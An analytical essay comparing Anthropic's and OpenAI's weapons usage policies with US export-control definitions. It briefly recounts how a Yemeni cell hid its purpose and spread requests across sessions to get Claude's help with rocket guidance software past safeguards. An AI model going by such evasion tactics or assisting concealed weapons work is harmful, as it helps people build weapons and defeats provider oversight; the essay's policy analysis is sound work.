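# How AI usage policies could define prohibited military assistance, drawing on export controls

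## Two systems of rules and the problem they share

Companies that run AI models publish usage policies, which are contractual rules on what anyone may use the models for. Most of the large companies have short bans on weapons work, which take up one line in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and six clauses in Anthropic's *Usage Policy*. Export controls, a much older body of rules with an overlapping aim, are laws that require government permission before certain goods, software, information or help go to foreign countries or foreign persons. The officials who run them have been defining weapons, weapons information and assistance for decades. An AI company that wants a more precise rule could borrow some of that drafting, though it is less clear how much of it would work in a usage policy.

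Take two requests. One engineer is building a drone that carries parcels, and asks an AI model for code that works out the drone's position from a satellite receiver, an accelerometer and a barometer, all of them slightly wrong. Another engineer asks for the same code for a drone that carries explosives. Both probably need a Kalman filter, a method that Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960 and that engineering students learn as a matter of course. The filter predicts where the vehicle should be by now, compares the prediction with a new sensor reading, and moves the estimate part of the way towards the reading. In one dimension the correction is:

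new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction), where K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance (the expected squared error) of the prediction and R is the variance of the reading, and the formula has no term for the cargo. A noisy sensor makes R large and K small, so the estimate stays close to the prediction.

Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, has already dealt with a case like the second engineer's. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to work on a guided rocket. The cell had Claude fit an open-source autopilot to a phone-class flight computer and write the control and position-estimation software. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but missed others, partly because the engineers hid the software's purpose and spread the work over many sessions.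 The engineers test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why it had failed. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon, but acknowledges that it saw only part of the programme. The same report covers a Russian freelance team that was building an attack-drone swarm. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, eight of which contained only ordinary freelance work.

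The problem is getting more pressing because the models are getting better at the engineering. In an interview reported in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the models had been worse at optimising drone or missile software a year earlier. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes simulations in which models wrote flight code for a small drone, flew it, read the logs and tried again. In one of the three tests, which had no target, the drone had to reach a series of waypoints in wind while its satellite positioning dropped out or gave false positions. When the signal only dropped out, code by Claude Opus 5 typically brought the drone to within 15 to 20 metres of its destination. Anthropic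 counts that as a weapons-relevant skill, and it is one, but a parcel company flying drones between tall buildings would want it too. Anthropic expects its new weapons classifiers to be "imperfect" for this reason.

### Where an AI company can draw the line

A company can try to separate the two engineers at five layers, and the layers differ mostly in what the company knows at each.

The policy text is the easiest place to name a purpose, since a company can forbid weapons work there regardless of what the code looks like. Anthropic applies its policy to everyone who submits inputs, including the end users of other companies' products built on Claude, but the text alone doesn't block prohibited requests.

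Model training is the next layer. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes policy staff working with the people who fine-tune the model, so that it learns to decline some requests and to discuss sensitive subjects without refusing outright. A trained model can draw on the conversation and ask what the drone is for, but it usually can't check the answer.

Safeguard classifiers come next. They are separate models that read requests and answers as they pass and can steer or stop a reply. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile, spent a year probing Anthropic's model Claude and then gave the company a list of indicators that distinguish weapons development from talk of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how staff turned the list into a classifier. This may be the closest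 anyone has come to converting a government's list of concerns into software that runs during a chat. A classifier can draw the line in a different place from the usage policy, and under Anthropic's policy a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

Anthropic can also enforce its rules at the account level by warning a user, slowing or limiting access, or suspending or closing the account. This enforcement draws on a longer record. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and reviews the summaries for patterns that no single exchange would reveal, a method it describes for computer-use tools and cyber misuse. Detecting cases like that of the Yemeni cell, which divided its work across sessions, requires this kind of review.

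Finally, contracts let a company treat a known customer differently from the public. OpenAI must review and approve any use of its services for national security purposes. Its agreement with the US Department of War combines written limits on autonomous weapons with technical ones: the models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates its own classifiers on them, and cleared OpenAI staff stay involved (OpenAI, *Our agreement with the Department of War*, 2026). Contracts are the layer at which the company knows most about who is asking, but they cover the fewest people.

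### How export controls work

Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules for military items, "export" means more than sending a defense article (an item on the government's munitions list) out of the country. It also includes releasing technical data about such an article to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a "deemed export"; FindLaw reproduces that part of the definition. Performing a defense service, meaning certain kinds of help with defense articles, for a foreign person anywhere is also an export, according to the part of the definition reproduced by CustomsMobile. So an American engineer who explains a controlled missile component to a foreign colleague in Ohio has made an export. The licence requirement in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, covers disclosure in person, by telephone or electronically.

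Two US departments divide the work of controlling exports. The State Department runs the ITAR under the Arms Export Control Act, according to its 2022 notice reorganising the definitions, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations*. Its control list is the US Munitions List. Stony Brook University tells its researchers that no article on the list can go abroad without a licence or an exemption. A licence permits a particular transaction, and to get one the exporter tells the government what is being sent, to whom and for what use.

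The Commerce Department runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover less sensitive military items and dual-use items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. Its Commerce Control List gives each kind of item a number, such as 4A004 for certain computers, including "neural computers". CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes two further kinds of control. End-user controls restrict what can be shipped to named organisations. Catch-all controls cover unlisted items when the exporter knows that they will help to make or use missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and "knows" here includes awareness of a high probability. Commerce can also privately send a company what practitioners call an "is-informed" letter, which notifies it that a given transaction now needs a licence, even if the list doesn't require one.

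Much of what is on these lists comes from four groups of supplier states. The members of each group agree on what to control, and each member then writes those controls into its own law. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, gives the groups' dates and coverage.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group dates from 1975, the year after India tested a nuclear device. Its members coordinate controls on nuclear equipment, materials and technology.

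The Australia Group followed in 1985 and deals with exports that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It also helps its members comply with the treaties that ban those weapons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

The Missile Technology Control Regime, which began in 1987, covers missiles, rockets and drones that can deliver weapons of mass destruction, as well as related dual-use items.

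The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996 to succeed a Cold War committee, is a voluntary regime covering conventional arms and related dual-use goods and technologies. Its munitions list has separate entries for software and for technology, so it is the regime most relevant to the two drone engineers.

States that share control lists do not always apply them the same way. SIPRI finds that states differ over when software counts as "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item, and that many are unsure how the standards apply to AI models. Russia belongs to every group except the Australia Group, and SIPRI's 2026 yearbook reports that the war in Ukraine continues to affect the work of all four.

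### What limits the borrowing

Export controls are public law. Violations can bring heavy civil and criminal penalties, and the government has sources of information about foreign buyers that no company has. A usage policy is a private contract, and the most a company can usually do to enforce it is close the account and report what it knows to the authorities. The company has more freedom, though. It can rewrite its rules whenever it likes, forbid things that are legal, and make exceptions for customers it trusts. Vague wording is also less of a problem for a company than for a government that has to defend a prosecution in court. That probably helps explain why the policies are so short, and it means that a precise definition would mainly benefit users and the people who build the classifiers.

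The two systems also cover different people. CSET notes that export controls do not reach activity wholly inside the United States that involves no foreign person. If the engineer with the explosives is an American working alone in Texas, the work falls largely outside export law, but the usage policy still applies in full. An AI company could not easily copy the foreign-person test. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

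That order also exposed a deeper mismatch between transferring an item and answering a question. Commerce had used an is-informed letter. Such letters had typically concerned dealings with specific companies, never a whole model and all foreigners, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the use of export law unprecedented, and the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) called it a significant new application. Opinions on its legality varied. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the authority plausible and the facts unclear.

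Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical that access to a model counts as an export. A deemed export under the EAR requires a "release" of technology or source code, and someone who types a prompt and reads a reply never sees the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), architecture or code. Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. The likely counter-argument is that a rival could collect many answers and train its own model on them, a process called distillation, so that access gradually transfers the model. The essay replies that people can also reverse-engineer source code from a finished program, yet the EAR exclude finished programs from deemed exports.

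However, the essay credits Rozenshtein with an idea that is more useful for a usage policy, which is that a single answer, rather than the model, might be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop a listed item. The ITAR seem better suited to this approach than the EAR's list of goods because they already cover spoken disclosures and assistance. This suggests that an AI company will get more from export law's definitions of information and assistance than from its lists of equipment. But even those definitions assume that someone can examine the information before it is transferred, and a model's answer does not exist until a user asks for it.

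Export controls allow more time for review than an AI classifier has. An official can take weeks over a licence application before the transaction, and an exporter who notices a red flag, a sign that the goods may be headed for a forbidden use, must resolve it before shipping. A classifier has seconds and a few paragraphs of text. Anthropic compensates for this in cybersecurity with what it calls a safety margin. It deliberately sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. The same approach to flight software would block many engineers working on parcel drones. Anthropic names two programmes that offer something like a licence, in which users can apply for adjusted safeguards, but they cover cybersecurity and the life sciences and would not help drone engineers.

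### Five questions for any rule

A legislator and an AI company's policy writer would have to answer the same five questions before treating the two engineers differently.

1. What object does the work concern? The two drones may share an airframe, a flight computer and most of their code, so a rule needs some test for when a thing is a weapon, or part of one.
2. What information changes hands? The Kalman filter is in textbooks. A filter tuned to the measured behaviour of a particular missile is not.
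3. What act does the provider perform? Explaining a method, writing the code and working out why last night's test flight failed are different amounts of help, even when the subject is the same.
4. What is the purpose, who is the recipient, and how much must the provider know about either? The Yemeni cell concealed its purpose, so a rule that depends on stated intent would have missed it.
5. What authorisation does the user have? An engineer at a defence ministry may send the same request as the cell did, with the law and a signed contract on their side.

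## What AI usage policies forbid

Anthropic's ban on weapons work, in force since 12 November 2026, is about 160 words long. OpenAI's rule, part of a policy in force since 20 November, is ten words long: "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE". CBRNE stands for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
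| Forbidden acts | Developing, producing, modifying, designing and testing; operating weapons software; arming vehicles; planning the deployment of CBRN weapons or explosive devices | Development, procurement and use |
| Objects | Weapons, explosives, "dangerous materials", weapons software and components, delivery systems, precursors, biological and chemical agents | Conventional weapons and CBRNE |
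| Does the act have to be illegal? | Only when it is acquiring, selling or transferring conventional weapons | No |
| Does the user have to intend harm? | No such condition | No such condition |
| Exceptions | None in the weapons section; some government contracts have their own terms | Case by case, for partners that OpenAI approves |
| Export law | A ban on circumventing export controls on weapons | No mention |

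### Anthropic's weapons clauses

Anthropic introduces its six clauses with the words "This includes", so they are examples of what the heading, "Do Not Develop or Design Weapons", forbids. An activity that none of the clauses covers may still be prohibited.

The broadest clause bans developing, producing, modifying, designing or testing weapons, explosives and "dangerous materials". It also covers the "weapons functionalities of weapons systems", which Anthropic doesn't define. The phrase most likely limits the ban to the parts of a system that work as weapons. On that reading, Claude may help with a frigate's engines, desalination plant or galley, but not with its guns or missiles. The radar is harder to classify, because the same set may warn of other ships and find targets for the missiles. And if the frigate itself is a "weapon", the ban on designing weapons covers even the galley, and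 the narrower phrase makes no difference.

The same clause mentions "retrofitted hardware", which fits the Yemeni cell's rocket because its flight computer wasn't built as part of a weapon. Anthropic's wording covers the conversion, which a ban based only on the hardware's original purpose would not.

The clause ends with systems "designed to deliver lethal or destructive force". Earlier versions used harm to or loss of human life as the test. The new wording also covers a drone that destroys an unmanned radar station without hurting anyone. Read literally, it covers a wrecking ball too, and the word "explosives" covers the charges that quarry engineers routinely design. Anthropic presumably doesn't intend to prohibit quarrying, but the section doesn't exempt it.

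Anthropic's hacking rules exempt people who test their own systems or have the owner's permission, and its surveillance rules exempt journalism and content moderation. The weapons section of the same policy has no similar exemptions for quarrying, pest control or bomb disposal.

A separate clause forbids developing or operating software or components for the testing or operation of weapons. Anthropic's examples are targeting, fire control (working out where to aim and when to fire) and engagement (the attack itself). Whether software breaks this rule depends largely on what it is for. Both drones use the same Kalman filter, so the engineer with the explosives breaks the rule because of the code's purpose, and a reviewer could read every line without finding the violation. The clause also sets no limit on "components", and an ordinary screw can be a component of a missile. Export lawyers distinguish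 the screw from the guidance unit by asking whether someone "specially designed" the part, but Anthropic's clause has only the word "for" to separate them.

The verb "operate" extends this clause beyond engineers to a user who writes no code but has Claude run a finished targeting program.

Another clause in Anthropic's policy forbids turning drones, vehicles or any unmanned or autonomous platform into weapons, mounting weapons on them, and developing delivery systems for weapons. The second engineer therefore breaks three rules, by designing a weapon, writing software for it and arming a drone. A company whose drones shoot down other drones would probably break them too, since Anthropic makes no exception for defensive weapons.

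The parcel engineer breaks none of these rules but may have to meet the fairly precise safety requirements for drones in the policy's part about accidents. If Claude's outputs steer a drone through shared airspace without human approval, a qualified person must be able to watch the drone and stop it at any time. The drone, or a controller independent of the model, must also enforce any limits on speed or operating area. These requirements do not apply if Claude only writes code or waypoints and a qualified person reviews them before the drone uses them.

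Anthropic's usage policy mentions export law only in a clause on trade. The clause forbids acquiring, selling or transferring weapons illegally, and circumventing the controls on acquiring or transferring them, "including licensing or export controls". Legal trade is allowed, so a licensed dealer can ask Claude to help draft a sales contract, and an exporter can ask for help with a licence application. The standard terms forbid weapon design even when it is legal, so a fully licensed manufacturer still may not use Claude to design a rifle.

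This clause adopts export law's prohibitions without its definitions. It is also narrower than export law because it covers only controls on weapons. Evading controls on a machine tool, or on technical data about a missile, instead falls under Anthropic's general ban on breaking the laws of the user's jurisdiction. Those laws vary, so two users who ask for the same help with the same shipment could get different answers under the policy.

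For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for explosive devices, the list of forbidden acts is longer. It runs from design and synthesis through acquisition to deployment, including planning a deployment. Here, even legal acquisition is forbidden. The clause also covers delivery mechanisms and precursors, the ingredients used to make the weapon. An air force bomb is an explosive device, so a staff officer who asked Claude to plan an ordinary air strike would probably break this rule, even though the rule otherwise covers weapons of mass destruction and improvised bombs.

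The same clause bans developing "weapons-critical technology", and Anthropic's examples are all nuclear: the production of fissile material (which can sustain a chain reaction), enrichment, and device design. Enrichment also has a civilian use, since most nuclear power stations run on enriched uranium. An engineer who improves an enrichment plant for a power company is therefore developing a technology Anthropic lists as weapons-critical. Whether that breaks the rule depends on how far the opening words about weapons limit the examples that follow. Anthropic built its nuclear classifier to distinguish weapons work from discussion of nuclear energy, so it probably intends to ban enrichment work only when it is for weapons.

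The last clause forbids modifying, designing or testing biological or chemical agents to "adjust or optimize" certain properties, among them lethality, virulence (how severe a disease the agent causes) and persistence in the environment. This wording covers reducing a property as well as increasing it. A vaccine developer using one classic method reduces a virus's virulence until it no longer causes disease, and a pesticide chemist might reduce a compound's persistence so that it breaks down faster in soil. Both scientists could fairly argue that the clause doesn't apply to them because its heading is about weapons, but a classifier built from the clause alone might flag them anyway. Anthropic's verification programme for life scientists lets some of these people avoid such blocks.

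Anthropic's policy prohibits "battlefield management" outside its weapons section, under a rule against targeting or tracking people without their consent. The policy lists it as an example of forbidden surveillance, along with facial recognition and predictive policing. The rule now also covers the analysis of data that someone has already collected, so a user breaks it by asking Claude to search last week's drone footage for the movements of enemy soldiers.

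Anthropic, however, states that its policy governs how people use its products and does not categorically exclude any industry or line of business. An arms manufacturer can use Claude for payroll, canteen rotas and most correspondence. Unlike export law's end-user controls, Anthropic's weapons section names no organisations. That seems right, because Anthropic mostly can't check who its users are. But it means the manufacturer's accountants and missile designers may share an account, and Anthropic has to tell them apart by what they ask.

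### How Anthropic's rules grew

In June 2024, Anthropic's usage policy covered weapons in a single 23-word clause. It forbade users to make, alter, design, market or distribute weapons, explosives, "dangerous materials" or any other system meant to harm people. The clause came under a heading about "Illegal or Highly Regulated Weapons or Goods", alongside drugs and human trafficking. The heading suggests a concern with trade, and the clause covered legal trade too, so on a literal reading a licensed gun shop could not ask Claude for an advertisement.

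The next version took effect in September 2025 and had four clauses, which are preserved in ConductAtlas' *Universal Prohibition on Weapons Development*, a record kept by a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. Anthropic dropped marketing and distribution from the list of prohibited activities and added illegal acquisition, so the policy no longer prohibited writing an advertisement for a gun shop. It also added separate bans on "weaponization and delivery processes", on getting around regulatory controls to acquire weapons or precursors, and on developing CBRN weapons and high-yield explosives.

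Anthropic gave no public reason for these changes when it announced the new version. It presented the announcement, *Usage policy update* (2025), as a summary of some of the revisions. The announcement explained new rules on hacking, looser rules on political content, clearer language on law enforcement and a narrower scope for the high-risk requirements, but did not mention weapons.

Anthropic disclosed more a year later. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that most of the new text clarifies existing rules, that Claude now does longer and more independent work, and that the revision draws on misuse Anthropic had seen over the past year, including weapons development. The Chinese technology site IT之家, citing The Verge, reported in *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026) that Anthropic had found several attempts to use Claude to develop guidance or control software for weapons.

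News outlets disagreed about whether Anthropic had widened the ban. IT之家 reported that the company had extended it to software, components and the arming of drones. *Anthropic заборонила ображати Claude* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, treated the same passage as a statement of what the ban covers, which is closer to Anthropic's own account.

Anthropic is mostly right about the engineering. Writing guidance software for a rocket is helping to design it, which the 2025 text already forbade, and arming a drone is "weaponization" on any ordinary reading. The coverage of operating weapons does look new. The 2025 weapons clauses covered people who make or obtain weapons, so they probably would not have applied to a user who had Claude run a finished fire-control program, though the bans on violence and on battlefield management might have.

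In 2026, Anthropic also extended its trade clause to cover selling and transferring weapons. The 2025 version covered only people who evade controls to acquire weapons, which left out sellers. Export controls apply mainly to the person who sends the goods, so the change brings the clause closer to the law it mentions.

### OpenAI and the word "military"

OpenAI's ban on developing weapons has survived every revision since 2023. Its treatment of the military has changed much more.

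On 10 January 2024 OpenAI removed the words "military and warfare" from its policy. The Intercept reported the deletion two days later in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). In *Experts fear OpenAI quiet deletion of the ban on use of ChatGPT*, Biddle (2024) quoted the old policy, which forbade "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and gave both weapons development and "military and warfare" as examples. According to the news site Verdict, the new version kept a ban on using the service "to harm yourself or others" and gave developing or using weapons as an example.

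OpenAI offered two reasons. It wanted universal principles that people could easily remember and apply, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems*. It also said the old word was too broad. A spokesperson quoted by Army Technology pointed to the company's work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and said it had not been clear whether the old policy allowed such work.

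The old rule listed military activity as an example of activity with a high risk of physical harm, but the DARPA project involved fixing bugs in open-source software, which carries very little. Readers could therefore have disagreed in good faith about whether the rule allowed the project. But OpenAI could have solved that problem with an exception for harmless military work. Instead, it deleted the reference to military activity, and its spokesperson Niko Felix would not tell The Intercept whether the ban on harming others still ruled out military use in general.

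In AI Now Institute's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for Military and Warfare*, Sarah Myers West, managing director of the institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, called the remaining language vague and asked how OpenAI meant to enforce it. She also objected to the change being made when armed forces were using AI to choose targets in Gaza. She had a strong case on the wording, at least. Armies exist partly to harm others, so a ban on harming others either rules out much of what they do or contains an unwritten exception.

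By 29 October 2025 OpenAI had adopted the ten-word line on weapons that it still uses. Weapons now had their own entry, so nobody had to show that a particular weapon would harm anyone. The line also covered procurement and named conventional weapons, so it is not possible to argue that OpenAI was worried only about mass casualties. According to its changelog, OpenAI made the revision because it wanted one set of policies across all its products.

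OpenAI's next revision of the policy, in October 2026, kept this line and added the approval rule for national security and law enforcement work. OpenAI may grant exceptions to particular partners after looking at who they are, what they propose and what safeguards they have. The policy thus first forbade military use, then didn't mention it, and now requires permission for it. An army clerk may need OpenAI's approval to summarise a delivery schedule, but Anthropic's policy, read literally, doesn't require approval for this.

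The policy refers approved partners to OpenAI's *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, which contains a large exception to the ban on weapons "use". Uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed", although systems that automate substantial parts of the process get closer scrutiny. OpenAI also declines to separate offence from defence, arguing that the same capability can be either, depending on its purpose, context and intended effects. An air-defence missile, for example, can protect a city or an invading army. Anyone who wants to add an exception for defensive weapons to a usage policy has to answer that argument.

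OpenAI expects its decisions on particular cases to form something like "case law". Courts usually publish their case law, whereas OpenAI promises to share its precedents within the company and to communicate any resulting changes to the principles. Outsiders may therefore have little besides the ten words to tell them what OpenAI means by "weapons use".

### Terms without definitions

Neither company defines the main terms of its ban. There are reasons to leave them undefined: a reviewer can use common sense in harmless cases, such as a demolition firm using a wrecking ball, and a precise definition would show a determined user exactly how far they could go without breaking the rule. But without definitions, honest users near the edge have to guess what is allowed, and the ban is harder to turn into a classifier.

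"Weapon" is the obvious example. OpenAI and Anthropic are presumably more concerned about missiles than deer rifles, but neither has written down a threshold of size, destructive power or military purpose that would separate the two. OpenAI forbids weapons procurement whether or not it is legal, so the wording covers a hunter who asks ChatGPT to compare two rifles before buying one, though hardly anyone, probably including OpenAI, would read it that way. Anthropic's policy allows the purchase if it is legal, but it forbids modifying weapons, and the wording covers a hunter who asks Claude how to fit a more comfortable stock.

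The word "develop" raises a different problem. Suppose a government test-fires a missile, and an arms-control analyst asks a model to estimate its range from published photographs. The analyst needs much of the physics that the missile's designer needed, but is not developing anything. The same is true of a student writing about why early guided missiles missed, or a game studio that wants its missiles to fly convincingly. All three seem to be allowed, because both companies' prohibitions apply to what users do with the service, and none of these users is developing a weapon. But the model has to decide whether to give an answer, and the same answer could go to the analyst or to a designer who claims to be one. The weapons provisions include no rules on which explanations a model may give.

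Anthropic's ban on testing has a similar gap. Engineers fly a new drone many times in simulation before risking the hardware, and Anthropic doesn't specify whether a simulated flight counts as a test. If simulated flights don't count, the ban on testing excludes a good part of modern weapons development, though "develop" and "design" would probably cover it.

The phrase "dangerous materials" has been in Anthropic's policy since at least June 2024 and has remained through two rewrites of the text around it. Petrol, chlorine and drain cleaner are all dangerous materials in the everyday sense. The end of the clause, "designed to deliver lethal or destructive force", might narrow the phrase, since it could apply to the whole list or only to the "other systems" just before it. If it applies only to the systems, a chemist who reformulates a drain cleaner with Claude's help is breaking the policy.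 If it applies to the whole list, the phrase covers only materials designed to deliver force, which are mostly explosives that the clause already bans by name.

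## What counts as a weapon

Export law has no general definition of a weapon. The US Munitions List sorts "defense articles" into 21 categories, which include missiles, fighter-jet simulators, and certain face paints. An object is on the list if an entry names it, if it passes a measurable threshold, or if it was specially designed for use with another listed article.

### Names and thresholds

Some entries in eCFR's *The United States Munitions List*, such as those for bombs, torpedoes and naval mines, only name the item. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and Definitions* states that the intended use of an article after export is not, by itself, a factor in whether the ITAR apply, so a torpedo bound for a museum is still on the list.

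Listing by name also works for toxins, since a chemist can usually identify exactly which one they are working with. Anthropic used the Australia Group's list when it judged an account that was doing research on venom toxins. The list gave it an outside reference, because the clause on biological and chemical agents in its own policy doesn't name any. But research on a listed toxin is weak evidence of weapons work. The Australia Group lists conotoxins, which come from cone snail venom, and doctors prescribe a synthetic copy of one of them for severe pain. The group exempts conotoxins in packaged medicines, but that exemption doesn't cover a chemist's research into new conotoxin drugs.

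Governments classify rockets and drones by range and payload because harmless and dangerous ones share the same names. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) sets its threshold at a range of 300 kilometres with a payload of 500 kilograms. According to the MTCR, its strictest controls, Category I, apply to complete rockets and drones above that threshold and to their main subsystems and production facilities. Rockets and drones that reach 300 kilometres with a smaller payload fall into Category II. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs the EAR, applies a "strong presumption of denial" to Category I exports and reviews Category II exports case by case, according to its *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

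A drone that can carry 600 kilograms for 400 kilometres is in Category I, and one that can carry only 50 kilograms that far is in Category II. One that carries 600 kilograms for 200 kilometres is in neither category, unless it can reach 300 kilometres with a lighter load.

The munitions list also defines how to measure range. A drone's range is the one-way distance it can fly in still air, at the most economical speed and height, with no fuel held in reserve. A delivery drone that normally flies 160 kilometres out and 160 back therefore has a range of at least 320 kilometres. Because range measures what the drone can do, neither operating restrictions nor its owner's promises lower the figure.

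An AI company might like thresholds because two reviewers with the same figures should reach the same answer. But people who want help with a position filter don't normally mention range and payload, and the filter is the same whether the range is just below or just above a 300-kilometre threshold.

### The "specially designed" test

Weapon parts are too numerous to name individually, so many export control entries end with a phrase such as "and specially designed parts and components therefor". Exporters then apply a two-stage test, which practitioners call "catch" and "release".

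eCFR's *Specially designed* covers items in two ways. The first applies to an item whose development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function that the list controls. The regulation's example is an underwater vehicle for divers that can dock with a submarine. The second is much wider and applies to any part, component, accessory, attachment or software for use in or with a defense article. Accessories are things a product can work without; the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed Decision Tool Glossary* gives the example of the grass bag on a riding lawnmower.

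Taken alone, the wide catch would cover every screw in a missile. Five releases cut it back. An item is not specially designed if:

1. the government has already ruled that it belongs under the EAR;
2. it is a fastener, washer, spring, wire, solder or one of a few similar things;
3. it has the same function and performance, and the same or equivalent form and fit, as an item used in a product that has reached production and isn't named on the munitions list;
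4. its developers knew that it would be for both listed and unlisted products; or
5. its developers made it for general purposes, with no particular product or type of product in mind.

Suppose a company makes an aluminium bracket that holds a camera under a crop-survey drone. A manufacturer of bomb racks, which are on the munitions list, starts buying the bracket to hold a camera on the rack. The narrow catch doesn't apply because the bracket has no special properties. The wide catch does, because the bracket is now a part for use in a defense article. The first release doesn't apply because there has been no government ruling. The second, for fasteners, lists screws, clips and rivets but not brackets. The third applies because the same bracket is used on a crop-survey drone that is in production and isn't on the list. The munitions list therefore doesn't cover the bracket, regardless of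 what its designer intended.

Suppose the rack's manufacturer orders a sturdier version of the bracket that can withstand the jolt when a bomb drops. Extra screw holes might have left the bracket "equivalent", but its performance is now different, so the third release probably doesn't apply. The fourth would still apply if the bracket's maker had planned from the start to sell the sturdy version to survey firms too. It would need documents from the time of development, such as a marketing plan or a contract, to prove it. Without them the sturdy bracket stays specially designed, even though an identical bracket from a company with better records could be released.

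The test also applies to software, including the code for the Yemeni cell's rocket. The cell started from an open-source autopilot that already flew civilian drones, so the third release would probably exempt the autopilot. The control software that Claude wrote for the rocket would have no such history of civilian use.

Purpose therefore does matter in export law, but the relevant purpose is the developer's while the item was being developed. Other rules cover what a buyer later does with it. Users usually ask an AI model about an object while they are still designing it, so the conversation is itself a record from the time of development. This makes the test fit a chat better than one might expect, though a user who knows this can tailor what they write to pass it.

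### Classifying an item and asking for a ruling

The order in which an exporter applies these tests can change the result. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an exporter starts with the item's general characteristics, finds the likely category of the munitions list, and looks for a specific entry. If both a named entry and a catch-all for parts describe the item, the named entry applies. The exporter runs the "specially designed" test only if the entry uses that phrase. A listed article stays under the ITAR after someone builds it into an unlisted product, so a listed gunsight mounted on a tractor is still controlled.

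If no entry on the munitions list covers an item, the exporter checks Commerce's list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Order of Review* puts the "600 series", military items that the ITAR once covered, first. It also puts spacecraft ahead of ordinary entries. An item that matches no entry is labelled EAR99. Exporters can often ship EAR99 items without a licence, though not to every user or for every use.

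Anyone unsure whether the munitions list covers an item can ask the State Department for a ruling, called a commodity jurisdiction determination. The application includes specifications, brochures and the item's design history. Officials from State, Defense and Commerce consider that history along with the item's form, fit, function and performance. State must give a preliminary response within ten working days. If it has not given a final answer after 45 days, the applicant can ask for faster handling. An applicant who disagrees with the ruling can appeal twice within the department.

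Anthropic's policy gives users no way to find out in advance whether a product counts as a weapon. OpenAI's approval process for national security work comes closer, but it doesn't classify products. A ruling would help a company that asks a model hundreds of questions about one drone. The AI provider's staff could examine the drone once and attach the result to the company's account, instead of relying on a classifier to assess it with each question. This would take staff time, and someone would have to notice when the drone changed.

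### Hard cases

Five objects show how much the munitions list differs from Anthropic's functional wording, "designed to deliver lethal or destructive force", and from OpenAI's unqualified term "weapons".

Anglers use hobby drones with payload releases to drop bait, and rescuers use them to drop life jackets. The release alone doesn't put a drone on the munitions list. Hanging a grenade from it does, because the list covers aircraft "that are armed", crewed or not, whatever their designers intended. Anthropic's ban on arming drones leads to the same result. But a customs officer can look at the finished drone and see a grenade, whereas Claude may see only an earlier request for a release mechanism, with no mention of the load.

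The American drone rules of August 2026 include a helpful test for this. Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs* reports that an exporter should check a drone against the military entry on Commerce's list if a designer added even one feature for a military customer that a civilian version wouldn't also have. A model could apply much the same test to a design. Bait releases and the parcel engineer's filter would pass, but an arming switch would not.

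A **sounding rocket** carries scientific instruments into the upper atmosphere and falls back. It isn't designed to deliver force, so Anthropic's functional wording doesn't cover it. Export law is much stricter. The munitions list covers rockets of every size, and the 300-kilometre threshold only determines how strictly they are controlled. Hobby rockets are exempt only if they are made of paper, wood, fibreglass or plastic, use a consumer motor, and have no GPS or radio control. Export law's approach makes more sense on engineering grounds, because a guided sounding rocket differs from a missile mainly in what it carries. The MTCR calls the technology of a space launcher "virtually identical" to that of a ballistic missile.

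An AI company shouldn't simply copy the munitions list's entry for rockets. The listing requires exporters to get permission, but American students can still build rockets in the United States. In a usage policy without a licensing system, the same entry would ban all help with university rocketry. It might work better as a trigger for closer review.

The munitions list includes body armour that meets or exceeds RF3, the top level in the US National Institute of Justice's standard, and Commerce controls the lower levels. Armour isn't a weapon in ordinary English and it delivers no force, so neither AI policy seems to cover it. Governments control it because it gives soldiers an advantage, which is a different concern from preventing harm. A company that copied the whole munitions list into its policy would refuse to help with police vests.

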